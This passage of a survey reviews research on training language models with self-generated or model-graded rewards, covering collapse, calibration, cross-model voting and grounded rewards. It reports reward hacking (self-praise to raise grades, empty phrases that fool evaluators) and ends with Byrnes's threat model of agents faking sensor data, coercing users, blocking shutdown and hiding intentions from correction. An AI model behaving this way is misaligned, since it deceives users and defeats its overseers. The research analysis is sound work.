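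Pang and colleagues attribute the gains to evaluation being easier than generation, but their direct test of this is unconvincing. FLAN-T5-Large wrote an acceptable sentence from a list of given words 27% of the time, and judged such sentences correctly 42% of the time. A judge that rejected every sentence would have been right 73% of the time. The two percentages also don't show whether the model accepted a larger share of good sentences than of bad ones, which training requires. The improvement during training is better evidence that the judgements carried some information.

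### Two meanings of calibration

Self-grading would be safer if models could report how likely they are to be wrong. A model's confidence can be *calibrated* in two senses. *Faithful calibration* means that stated confidence matches how consistently the model gives an answer, and *factual calibration* means that it matches how often such answers are correct. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 19 of 20 attempts, a stated confidence of 95% is faithful but badly misleading, because the capital is Canberra.

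Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, a paper from Yale and Google, trained models mainly for faithful calibration. The model attaches a confidence $c_i$ to each sentence it writes. A second model then checks whether other sampled responses to the same question agree with the sentence. Agreement counts as 1, contradiction as 0 and silence on the matter as 0.5, and the average is the model's *intrinsic confidence*, $g_i$. For a response with $N$ sentences, the main reward is

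$$r_{\text{faith}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(c_i-g_i)^2\right]$$

In the Sydney example, the model receives the full reward of 1 for stating a confidence of 0.95, but 0.28 for stating 0.10, which would serve the user better.

Their new element, metacognitive feedback, also asks the model to predict how faithful its stated confidences are. The prediction, $F_{\text{pred}}$, is a number from 0 to 1. Training compares it with $F_{\text{gold}}$, the share of sentences whose stated confidence was within 0.10 of the intrinsic one:

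$$Z=1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

If a response is more faithful than its group's average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by $1+Z$. A perfect prediction doubles that part, and one that is off by 0.5 multiplies it by 1.75.

The table gives averages over ten sets of questions. Faithful calibration has a maximum of 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between intrinsic confidence and correctness, so lower is better.

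| Model and training | Faithful calibration | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 0.60 | 0.33 | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without metacognitive feedback | 0.77 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.26 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 0.31 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, without metacognitive feedback | 0.51 | 0.26 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B, with metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 0.19 | 57% |

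Metacognitive feedback improved the Llama model's faithfulness but worsened its Brier score. The Brier score here uses the model's consistency, not its stated confidence, so no column directly measures whether users can rely on that stated confidence.

Liu and colleagues suggest that metacognitive feedback avoids the late decline found with other internal rewards. Their experiments are weak evidence for this. The total reward also included correctness and factual calibration, both based on known answers, so it was not purely self-generated. They also kept the checkpoint with the best faithful calibration from each run, which would hide any later decline in that measure.

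Faithful calibration can't detect lock-in. A model that has completely locked in a mistake repeats it every time, so it would score perfectly on faithfulness by reporting 100% confidence.

### Graders and goblins in deployed models

Developers already take precautions against weak graders. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report on models that simulate the environments in which AI agents work, warns, citing earlier research, that a model can raise its grade by adding praise of its own output. The developers therefore based part of the reward on fixed rules, which the grader's biases cannot affect.

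A grader can also look better than it is if developers test it on too few examples. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

A harmless example shows how a rewarded habit can spread through deployed models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began using small creatures so often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The word was therefore nearly 80 times as frequent per response with that personality as without it.

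The first error came from a reward OpenAI designed to encourage the Nerdy style, not from the model's grading of its own work. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to be higher for responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI doesn't say whether a model computed the reward.

The models' own output then seems to have spread the habit. The reward applied only to responses with the Nerdy prompt, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. OpenAI also reused model-written responses for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

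In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these words.

This resembles a self-confirming loop started by an outside reward, but it is unclear how much each step contributed. OpenAI's comparison of responses to the same tasks with and without the words is good evidence that the reward favoured them. However, OpenAI reports no comparison model trained without the recycled responses, which it would need to show that they kept the habit going. The increase in GPT-5.5 could have come from the reward, the recycled responses or both.

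Goblins are also easy to notice and count. If a reward favoured a plausible factual error in the same way, users might not notice it, and counting how often the claim appeared would not show that it was false.

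## Remedies that use only other models or the model's own signals

A developer who has no correct answers to train on can still change which model votes on an answer, or how much each vote counts in the update. In published experiments, these changes delay collapse and sometimes bring test scores close to those from training with gold rewards. None of them checks answers against the ground truth, so a mistake can persist if every voter makes it.

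### Pooling the votes of several copies

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* proposes RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards), which replaces a model's own vote with a pooled one. In the main experiments, two copies of a model each write eight responses to a question. The program calculates the share $\bar p_j$ of the pool that gives each answer $j$, and takes the most common answer, $m$, as the pseudo-label. A response ending in $j$ earns

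$$r=(1-\alpha)\,\bar p_j+\alpha\,\mathbf 1[j=m]$$

where $\mathbf 1[j=m]$ is 1 for the winning answer and 0 for any other. The weight $\alpha$ is the pool's confidence in the winner, based on its share of the votes and the probabilities of the tokens in the responses. A confident pool gives almost the ordinary majority-vote reward, while a divided one gives the runners-up partial credit.

The program also limits how many responses with each answer enter the update, and it sets a lower limit for the winning answer when confidence is low. Each copy trains on different questions, so the copies diverge. After training, the program merges them into one model.

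In the earlier example, a model gave 12 five times and the correct answer, 14, three times. If a second copy gives 12 twice and 14 six times, 14 wins the pooled vote nine to seven, and the reward favours 14 for both copies. If the second copy also gives 12 five times and 14 three times, the wrong answer wins ten to six.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics tests. The model scored 37.5% with RLER, 35.3% with the best self-reward baseline and 38.9% with gold rewards. Tan and colleagues report the RLER result as 6.2% above the baseline and 3.6% below gold, which are relative differences. The absolute differences are 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points.

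The benefit of RLER varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic with a small Qwen model, RLER with four copies reached 71.5%, compared with 60.4% for the best baseline and 93.2% for gold rewards. Most of its gain over simple majority voting came from pooling votes, which alone raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.6%. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, RLER beat the best baseline by only 0.3 points.

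RLER slowed the loss of correct answers but did not stop it. Before training, the small model solved 89.2% of the arithmetic problems at least once in 16 attempts. That share fell to 60.2% with majority voting and 75.8% with RLER, but rose to 95.5% with gold rewards.

The copies in RLER start with the same weights and therefore the same misconceptions. At first, the pooled vote on DAPO was only 0.5 percentage points more accurate than the average copy. This advantage rose to 4.9 points during training, then fell to 2.1 by the end. Using eight copies instead of two, with the same total number of responses, did not improve the final score. RLER can't detect an error that wins the pooled vote, and the copies are most likely to agree on errors they had from the start.

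### Rewarding one model by another's vote

Co-RL, from Yang and colleagues, removes the learner from its own vote entirely. Two models with separate parameters answer the same question, and each model's majority answer becomes the pseudo-label for the other. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are their probabilities of answering correctly, the average changes are

$$\frac{dp_A}{dt}=q(p_A)\,\phi(p_B),\qquad \frac{dp_B}{dt}=q(p_B)\,\phi(p_A)$$

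Here $\phi(p)$ is the chance that a model's vote is right minus the chance that it is wrong. The factor $q(p)$ is always positive and sets the speed, so A's direction depends only on B, and vice versa. For groups of three responses, $q(p)=\sqrt2\,\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2$ and $\phi(p)=6p^2-4p^3-1$.

Suppose the models disagree, with $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.2$. Then $\phi(p_A)$ is 0.94 and $\phi(p_B)$ is −0.79. B improves at a rate of $0.034\eta$, while A gets worse at $0.009\eta$, because a confident policy changes slowly. By the time B reaches 0.5, A has fallen to about 0.86. After that, both votes are usually right and both models approach 1. If B had trained on its own votes, it would have converged to the wrong answer.

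If both models favor the wrong answer, with $p_A=0.4$ and $p_B=0.3$, both votes usually pick the wrong answer and both probabilities fall toward zero. $p_A$ falls almost three times as fast as it would under A's own votes, because B favors the wrong answer more strongly.

Yang and colleagues prove that both models end up right if their starting probabilities for the correct answer add up to more than 1, and wrong if the sum is less than 1. When the models disagree, the one that starts closer to 1/2 switches to the other's answer. The proof uses a quantity that compares the two models' distances from 1/2 and stays constant during training.

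This rule can also make a model worse. If A starts at 0.7 and B at 0.2, training with B moves A to the wrong answer, although A would have kept the correct one if trained alone. Compared with separate self-training, Co-RL doubles the share of possible starting pairs from which both models end up right, from a quarter to a half, but it also doubles the share from which both end up wrong by the same amount. The method therefore raises accuracy only if the more confident model is usually right when the two disagree.

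The equations treat all wrong answers as the same answer, which makes shared failure look more likely than it is. If B's most common answer is 9 and A gives only 12 and 14, none of A's responses earns a reward, so A doesn't change.

In the main experiments, Yang and colleagues paired a Qwen model with a Llama model, trained them on mathematics problems, and gave one of them rephrased questions. The table shows average scores on seven tests of mathematics, programming and science.

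| Model | Untrained | Best earlier method without answers | Co-RL | Gold rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 56.7% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7% | 46.6% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

The gains over the earlier methods are small but consistent. Co-RL also outperformed training on gold rewards, but the tests included subjects outside the training data, so this lead doesn't mean that its labels were better. The difference in stability was larger. Majority-vote training of the 7B and 8B models broke down late in the run, and Co-RL finished about 22 percentage points higher on MATH-500.

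Mixing model families seems to help. By the end of training, two models from the same family gave the same majority answer on 79.8% of questions, compared with 68.4% for models from different families. Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.4% with a smaller Qwen partner and 58.2% with a Llama partner. Across 12 runs, those with lower agreement tended to have larger gains over majority voting. But some of the runs with lower agreement also used rephrased questions, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of mixing families.

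### Do different models make different mistakes?

Cross-model rewards depend on the models making different errors. They may not, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. Yang and colleagues tested this before any reinforcement learning by giving 500 mathematics problems to pairs of models, with one response per model. For comparison, they paired models with themselves, using a second random sample. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

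| Pair | Exactly one is right | Same wrong answer | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and itself | 19.0% | 5.2% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | 24.2% | 3.8% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 29.4% | 1.8% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-3B and itself | 22.0% | 4.4% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B | 31.2% | 2.4% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-3B and MiniCPM3-4B | 29.4% | 4.4% | 88% |

When a model is wrong, a partner from another model family is right more often than one from the same family. But models from different families can still make the same mistakes. Qwen2.5-3B gave the same wrong answer as MiniCPM3-4B, which comes from another developer, as often as it repeated its own wrong answer.

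The models' errors were also far from independent. Yang and colleagues measured the overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models succeed and fail on the same problems only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always do. It averaged 0.38 for pairs from different families and 0.53 for pairs from the same family. Some of this overlap may come from hard problems that most models get wrong, but with different wrong answers.

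The test probably underestimates how often models would share errors in training. A majority vote removes many of the random slips found in single responses and leaves each model's most common answer. If two models have the same most common wrong answer, their votes will match more often than their single responses do. Competition mathematics also allows many different wrong answers, whereas on other questions a popular misconception may lead several models to the same one.

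The counts are also small, since 1.8% of 500 problems is nine. So the premise partly holds for these models and problems, but the results can't show how well it would hold for factual claims or advice.

### Rephrased questions and a slower teacher

The answers used to check a model can also come from the model itself. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) changes the source of the pseudo-label in two ways. In the first, another model rewrites each question, and the learner answers both wordings. The learner's majority answer to each wording is the pseudo-label used to reward its responses to the other.

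In the second version, an averaged older copy of the model, called the teacher, casts the votes. After each step, the program updates the teacher's parameters by

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow a\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+(1-a)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

where the student is the model in training. The value of $a$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999. At 0.99, the teacher takes about 69 steps to replace half of its old parameters, and at 0.9999 it would take about 6,900. A sudden change in the student, such as giving the same answer to every question, therefore earns little reward at first. A third version combines the two methods, so that the teacher votes on the other wording.

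The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

| Model | Majority vote | Rephrased questions | Slow teacher | Both | Gold rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 78.6% | 78.4% | 80.6% | 81.6% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 73.4% | 73.8% | 77.8% | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 42.8% | 46.0% | 49.8% | 48.6% | 49.4% |

Rephrasing kept training stable on the easier MATH problems, but the model still collapsed when trained on DAPO. One proposed explanation is that the MATH questions allowed more varied rewriting. Even with rephrasing, a model can easily earn the full reward by answering 0 to every question, because its answers then match however the question is worded.

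Rephrasing a question can expose a mistake that depends on the wording. A model that misinterprets "at most 7" might interpret "7 or fewer" correctly. But rephrasing won't correct a mistake about the subject itself, such as how Python rounds numbers.

The slow teacher remained stable on both sets of problems. Its labels gradually improved during training, and Qwen3-8B-Base scored 80.6%. When the researchers froze the teacher, the accuracy of its labels barely changed and the model scored 78.0%. Slow updates are a useful compromise between fixed labels, which can't improve, and votes from the current model, which can deteriorate quickly. The teacher still can't correct an error it shared with the student from the start, and it will gradually absorb any new error that lasts long enough.

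### Penalties for weak consensus

Yu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RESTRAIN*, keep the model's own votes but change how much they count. Their method treats every sampled answer as a possible label. For each one, it calculates the update that would follow if that answer were correct, and then averages the updates using the weights

$$w_j=\frac{g(f_j)}{\sum_k g(f_k)}$$

where $f_j$ is the share of responses that give answer $j$, and $g$ is a bell-shaped curve with its peak at 1. The width of the curve, $\sigma$, determines how much weight goes to less common answers.

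The weighting slows the growth of a wrong majority but does not reverse it. With the recommended width of 0.5 and the usual Gaussian formula, a five-to-three split between the answers 12 and 14 gives weights of about 0.62 and 0.38. The two updates point in opposite directions, so the net push toward 12 is about a quarter as strong as under majority voting. With a 15-to-one split, the net push is about 70% as strong.

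If no answer gets at least three of the 16 votes, the method gives every response zero reward and subtracts 1 from its advantage. Yu and colleagues intend this to make the model try other lines of reasoning. Averaged over many groups, however, the penalty makes the model more likely to give the same answer at least three times in 16, whether or not that answer is right.

The remaining part gives each question a fixed weight based on how consistently the model answered it before training. When the researchers updated these weights during training instead, the model collapsed after about 100 steps.

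Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.0% on six tests after training on DAPO with RESTRAIN, compared with 42.2% with TTRL and 51.4% with gold rewards. RESTRAIN nearly matched gold rewards partly because of unusually high scores on two science tests. On the four mathematics tests, the model averaged 46.1% with RESTRAIN, 40.0% with TTRL and 49.0% with gold rewards. Training with RESTRAIN remained stable for about 1,600 steps, whereas TTRL began to collapse after about 50, which is strong evidence that RESTRAIN delays collapse.

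The result depended heavily on the settings, as these six-test averages show:

| Setting | Lower value | Chosen value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the weighting curve | 42.2% (at 0.25) | 51.0% (at 0.5) | 37.0% (at 1) |
| Size of the penalty | 44.0% (at 0.1) | 51.0% (at 1) | 39.1% (at 2) |
| Votes needed to avoid the penalty | 42.5% (at 2) | 51.0% (at 3) | 43.0% (at 5) |

Finding good settings this way requires a test with known answers, even though training does not. Yu and colleagues used the same settings for other models and datasets and beat TTRL each time, so developers may not need to tune the settings again. But the advantage was sometimes small. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 20.6% on five mathematics tests, compared with 19.3% under TTRL.

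RESTRAIN can't detect a wrong answer that has strong support. Such an answer avoids the penalty, and if the untrained model answered a question consistently but wrongly, that question gets a high weight throughout training.

### Lowering trust when learning looks incoherent

Zhang and colleagues, who described the identifiability gap in *Learning to Trust Experience*, propose a different remedy. Their method, self-diagnosis, leaves the reward unchanged but reduces the influence of experience that seems unreliable. It does so in three steps:

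1. Over the last 50 updates, measure how much the policy changes, how consistently it prefers the same action, and how much its entropy varies.
2. Every 1,000 steps, sort these measurements into a stable and an unstable cluster. The trust $w$ in an experience is the estimated probability that it belongs to the stable one.
3. Multiply the experience's contribution to the update by $w$, so that the parameters change by $-\eta\,w\,\nabla L$, where $L$ is the usual loss.

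Trust can recover later, so a period of unstable learning doesn't permanently exclude an experience.

The main tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that learns to run. When the researchers replaced 30% of the rewards with random values, the average score was 854 with self-diagnosis and 805 without it. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs, although the worst result improved more, from 383 to 634. When they randomized rewards only in certain states, self-diagnosis raised the average score from 1,054 to 1,914. These results suggest that the method can help when rewards are erratic, but they are not evidence that it helps when rewards are consistently wrong.

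In a further test, Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of every reward for the first 30% of training. Average trust fell, then recovered after the true rewards returned. They don't report a comparison run with true rewards throughout. Policies often change quickly at the start of training, so trust might have been low even without the reversal.

It isn't clear why a coherent falsehood should lower trust. A reversed reward defines a consistent task, running backwards, which the robot can learn smoothly, with a steady policy and clear preferences. If the true reward then returns, the policy has to change, and the correction may look less coherent than the error did. The method is more likely to work when false feedback conflicts with other experience, because the conflict pushes the learner in contradictory directions.

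A network can become more confident as it learns errors, as Zhang and colleagues found in an experiment with labelled data. They trained a small network for 20,000 steps to classify examples into ten categories. For the first 6,000 steps, they labelled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6, and then they restored the correct labels. They recorded the network's entropy, which falls as confidence rises, but did not use it to adjust training. Entropy fell quickly while the labels were false.

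After the correction, accuracy recovered to about 98%, but entropy stayed low. Zhang and colleagues conclude that performance can recover while internal beliefs remain misled. This is possible, but low entropy is weak evidence for it, because a network that is right 98% of the time should usually be confident. They don't describe a control run with correct labels throughout, which could have shown whether the early errors had a lasting effect.

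Entropy distinguished the false-label period from the later one fairly well, with a score of 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But entropy normally falls as a classifier learns, so it might separate early from late training even if every label were correct.

None of these experiments used a language model or a self-generated reward. A language model that had settled on a wrong answer would behave consistently on that question, so self-diagnosis would probably rate the experience as highly trustworthy.

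## Remedies that bring in outside evidence

When every voter makes the same mistake, only evidence that doesn't depend on the voters can correct it. Schaul's argument about closed systems supports this but doesn't show how much evidence is enough. In the self-play experiments, a gate that only ran each program twice kept an agreement reward useful for hundreds of steps. Outside evidence can also come from a few correct answers, an easy check or a measurement of what happened, and each exposes different mistakes.

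### A few correct answers among many questions

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* describes a method, RLME, in which an evaluator model answers a general question about each response, such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward depends on how likely the evaluator is to give the desired reply, such as "Yes". There can be several evaluators and several questions. If evaluator $j$ gives the desired reply to question $k$ with probability $p_{jk}$, the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

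$$r(x,y)=\sum_{j,k} v_j\,w_k\,\log p_{jk}$$

The developer chooses the weights $v_j$ for the evaluators and $w_k$ for the questions.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base solved school mathematics problems and evaluated its own solutions with its current weights. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching gold-reward training across six runs. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed, and many responses repeated the final answer or contained empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

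Adding three frozen evaluators from other model families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The model found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

The researchers got better results by putting the correct answers to some of the questions in the evaluator's prompt, so that it could compare them with the model's answers. Accuracy remained stable when they did this for 10% of the questions, and fell only slightly when they did it for 1%. In a set of 10,000 questions, 1% is 100 answers, which many developers could collect.

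The paper attributes this to the known answers anchoring the evaluator's judgments of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help, although the paper doesn't test this. If persuasive wording raises the probability of "Yes" from 95% to 99%, the reward rises by only 0.04, because it is already close to its maximum of zero. If the evaluator detects a wrong answer and gives "Yes" a probability of 1%, the reward is 4.6 lower than at 99%. This difference is about 110 times as large, so one known answer in a hundred could outweigh the gains from persuasion on all the other questions. RLME also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would have removed most of this difference.

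The empty phrases appeared on many questions, so even a small sample could expose them. Rare mistakes are harder to catch. If a misconception affects one question in five, a random sample of 100 known answers will almost certainly include some that expose it. If it affects one question in 1,000, the chance is only about 10%, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 known answers. The known answers in this experiment came from the same set of school problems as the unknown ones, so a developer who has answers only to easier questions can't assume that those answers would work as well.

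It takes even fewer resources to keep some known answers for testing and stop training when accuracy on them starts to fall. This avoids the collapse but does not fix the evaluator's weakness, and the model stops improving.

Rewarding correct answers does not check the reasoning that leads to them. In another experiment, the training prompts included the true answer, and the test prompts included a random one. Models trained with gold rewards often argued for whatever answer the prompt supplied. Training worked better here when the reward came from a model that judged whether the solution followed logically from the problem. The model trained this way solved over 80% of the test problems despite the misleading answers.

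### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

For some problems, an answer can be checked directly against the problem statement. In Countdown, a number puzzle, the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. With 3, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 29, one solution is 3 × 9 + 7 − 5. There are 7,680 ways to order, bracket and join four numbers using the four basic operations, though many are equivalent. Checking a proposed solution takes only three operations and confirming that each number is used once.

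He and colleagues used 4,000 such puzzles to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. Each model wrote an expression and then, in response to a second prompt, checked it against the rules. Its verdict was the reward. Both models were more accurate on 1,000 separate puzzles when trained with this reward than with an entropy reward.

Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate, which He and colleagues interpret as the model starting to exploit its own checking. Their accuracy then recovered to above 50%, while the share of correct expressions kept rising. The recovery is weak evidence that the checking improved, because a checker that accepted everything would be right exactly as often as the solver, and its accuracy would rise whenever the solver improved. The rise in correct expressions is better evidence that the verdicts were informative, because a program measured it independently.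 However, the runs lasted only about 500 to 600 steps, and some majority-vote runs collapsed later than that.

The result also depended on the wording of the checking prompt. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two prompts, the one that told it not to look for a new solution and to reject missing or malformed expressions immediately. A version of the model trained to follow instructions learned with both prompts, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. Without a program to mark the answers, a developer could easily have chosen the prompt that failed.

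He and colleagues class this as an external reward, and argue that such rewards can scale because a check on arithmetic, code or a formal proof stays reliable however capable the solver becomes. That is a good argument for checks carried out by a program, but in their experiment the model did the checking, and training changed the checker along with the solver. The outside element was the puzzle, which defined exactly what counted as correct. A calculator could have checked the answers without error, so the experiment is most relevant to tasks where the rules are clear but nobody has written a program to apply them.

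### Comparing a forecast with the outcome

A model's confidence can also be useful in training if outside evidence shows when it is misplaced. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, a paper from the software company Salesforce, train a model more strongly on the responses whose outcomes it failed to predict. After writing a response, the model forecasts success or failure, or reports that it is unsure. A verifier then checks the response. If the forecast was wrong, the method multiplies the response's contribution to the update:

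$$\ell^{\text{PH}}=(1+\alpha\,\xi)\,\ell^{\text{base}}$$

Here $\ell^{\text{base}}$ is the usual training loss, and $\xi$ is 1 after a wrong forecast and 0 after a right one. With the default $\alpha=1$, a response counts twice as much if the forecast was wrong, whether the model predicted success or failure.

The justification is a standard way of splitting up uncertainty. Let $y$ be 1 for success and 0 for failure, $s$ the situation, $a$ the response, and $c$ the information that only the verifier has. For a given $s$ and $a$,

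$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid c)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid c]\big)$$

The first term is randomness that remains when $c$ is known. The second is what the model could not have known when it responded, and Zhang and colleagues treat wrong forecasts as a sign of it. But a wrong forecast doesn't always mean a mistaken belief. If a model correctly puts its chance of success at 70%, its best single forecast is success, and that forecast will be wrong 30% of the time.

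The experiments tested the method on science questions and on choosing software tools, using the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The underlying training method was SDPO, which trains a model to imitate the predictions it would make after seeing feedback. The table compares putting extra weight on wrong forecasts with putting it on random responses or on all failures. "Overconfidence" is the share of responses forecast to succeed that failed, measured over the last five training steps.

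| Responses with extra weight | Science: accuracy | Science: overconfidence | Tools: accuracy | Tools: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 34.2% | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| Random | 65.4% | 33.3% | 58.2% | 36.3% |
| All failures | 65.1% | 25.0% | 58.1% | 39.3% |
| Wrong forecasts, α = 0.5 | 65.7% | 20.9% | 57.3% | 36.2% |
| Wrong forecasts, α = 1 | 64.0% | 23.9% | 58.2% | 33.6% |
| Wrong forecasts, α = 2 | 65.8% | 24.9% | 58.2% | 38.2% |

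Random extra weight improved accuracy about as much as the new method did, so the forecasts don't explain that gain. They do seem to affect overconfidence on the science questions. On the tool task, only $\alpha=1$ clearly beat random weighting.

The model's overconfidence fell mainly because it failed less often on the training questions, and it may not have become better at recognising its mistakes. On the science questions, correctly forecast failures remained rare throughout training, so the model still predicted success almost every time.

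In another test, the model acted as a personal assistant over several turns of conversation. With $\alpha=1$, the method raised the average score by 7.2 points over GRPO alone and by 15.3 points over SDPO alone. A language model judged the outcomes, so these results don't have the same outside check. With $\alpha=2$ and GRPO, overconfidence fell to 2.5%, but only because the model had begun to predict failure nearly every time.

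When a model has locked in a wrong answer, it predicts success and the verifier rejects the answer, so this method increases the weight where it is needed. But under GRPO, a group of identical wrong answers still produces no update, whatever its weight. A method that also learns from the content of the feedback, such as SDPO, doesn't need the responses to differ. In either case, every response used in training needs an outcome to compare with the forecast, so the weighting makes better use of outside evidence without reducing the amount required.

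### A young bird and its tutor

Young male zebra finches learn to sing without anyone grading their attempts. Each bird memorises the song of an adult tutor, usually its father, and then practises it. Nautilus' *What Birdsong Says About Motivation* (2025) reports that a bird may repeat the song up to 10,000 times a day with no obvious reward. It also reports that researchers studying five young males found that levels of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from rewards, closely followed how good each attempt was for the bird's age. The birds seem to learn from a reward produced in their own brains.

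*Correctness is its own reward* (2026), a modelling study in the journal eLife, proposes how a brain could build such a signal. In its model, a group of neurons receives two inputs, the sound of a song and a timing signal from the area that controls singing. While the tutor sings, the connections between excitatory and inhibitory neurons gradually change until inhibition cancels the activity the song would otherwise cause. When the bird later sings, the activity that remains is the error signal, which is low for a matching note and higher for a wrong one.

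The researchers compared four versions of this circuit with recordings from adult birds. They had played bursts of noise over the singing of some birds and had recorded others before and after deafening. The recordings best matched the version in which connections to and from inhibitory neurons change. The researchers then used that version's error signal as a negative reward for a simple learning program, which learned to reproduce the sounds of a tutor's song within 2,500 attempts.

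This result shows that the signal contains enough information to guide learning. One reviewer recommended claiming only that, not a full account of how birds learn to sing, because the learning program is highly simplified. Another pointed out that the general idea of self-guided reinforcement learning predates the study. The researchers have not yet revised the published preprint in response.

A songbird generates its own error signal by comparing its attempts with a tutor's song, which it memorized before it began practicing. A language model working on an unsolved problem has no such memory to compare its attempts with. The bird is also only copying its tutor, so in the model of birdsong learning, a flawed song would serve just as well as a target, and the bird would copy the flaws.

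The order of learning also matters. The model learns what to cancel from the tutor before it starts to practise. If the same connections kept adapting during practice, they could learn to cancel the bird's own wrong notes, creating a self-confirming loop in which the error signal would fade without any improvement in the song. A frozen judge and fixed labels protect a language model in a similar way, but the result will be correct only if the standard was right to begin with.

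### Rewards from measured consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. They call a reward *grounded* if it comes from those consequences, such as a rating of a cake recipe by someone who has eaten the cake. They contrast this with *human prejudgement*, in which an expert rates an action without seeing its results, for example by only reading the recipe. An agent trained on prejudgement can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues.

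Silver and Sutton's examples of such signals include heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor, and measured carbon dioxide levels for an agent working on climate change. These signals can show that a shared belief is false. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained only on human reasoning from an earlier era, which might explain physical events in terms of spirits or, if the era were later, Newtonian mechanics. Copies of that agent would agree with each other, so a vote among them would not reveal the problem. People moved past these ideas by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton write that an agent without such contact with the world becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

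The program AlphaProof shows how much a system can improve with outside checks. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, Schaul notes that mathematics is an unusually favourable case.

Silver and Sutton also recognise that maximising one measurement may not be what a user wants. They suggest a neural network that combines measurements according to the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The network would then adjust the combination over time based on the user's satisfaction, so a small amount of human feedback could correct the reward used for a much larger amount of learning.

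### When the measurement is the wrong goal

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful future AI will probably be reinforcement learning agents of this kind, but argues that the proposed rewards would make them dangerous. A fitness agent rewarded for the steps recorded by a wearable tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also force the user to exercise and stop them from switching it off.

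These examples show two different faults. With the paint shaker, the measurement is false, and a second sensor might expose it. With forced exercise, every measurement could be accurate and the user could be getting fitter. Better sensors wouldn't help there, because the fault is in what the reward leaves out.

User feedback could catch many such faults, which is the best argument for the two-level design. A user whose assistant gives annoying advice can report it, and the reward can change. Developers also watch for bad behaviour, switch the agent off, and change its reward or training. Byrnes accepts that this works now, but expects it to fail once agents can plan well enough to anticipate being corrected. Such an agent might hide its intentions until correction is no longer possible. If approval is part of the reward, the agent can also gain by influencing the person who gives it, a problem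 Byrnes returns to in a later post, *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*.

Neither side offers an experiment on agents of the kind they discuss. Silver and Sutton have the better case on the narrower question of self-confirming error, because a heart-rate reading doesn't improve just because the model rates its own advice highly. Byrnes's objection is strongest where an agent can change much more than the developer measures. A measurement can correct a wrong prediction about what an action will do, but it can't show whether the developer chose the right thing to measure.

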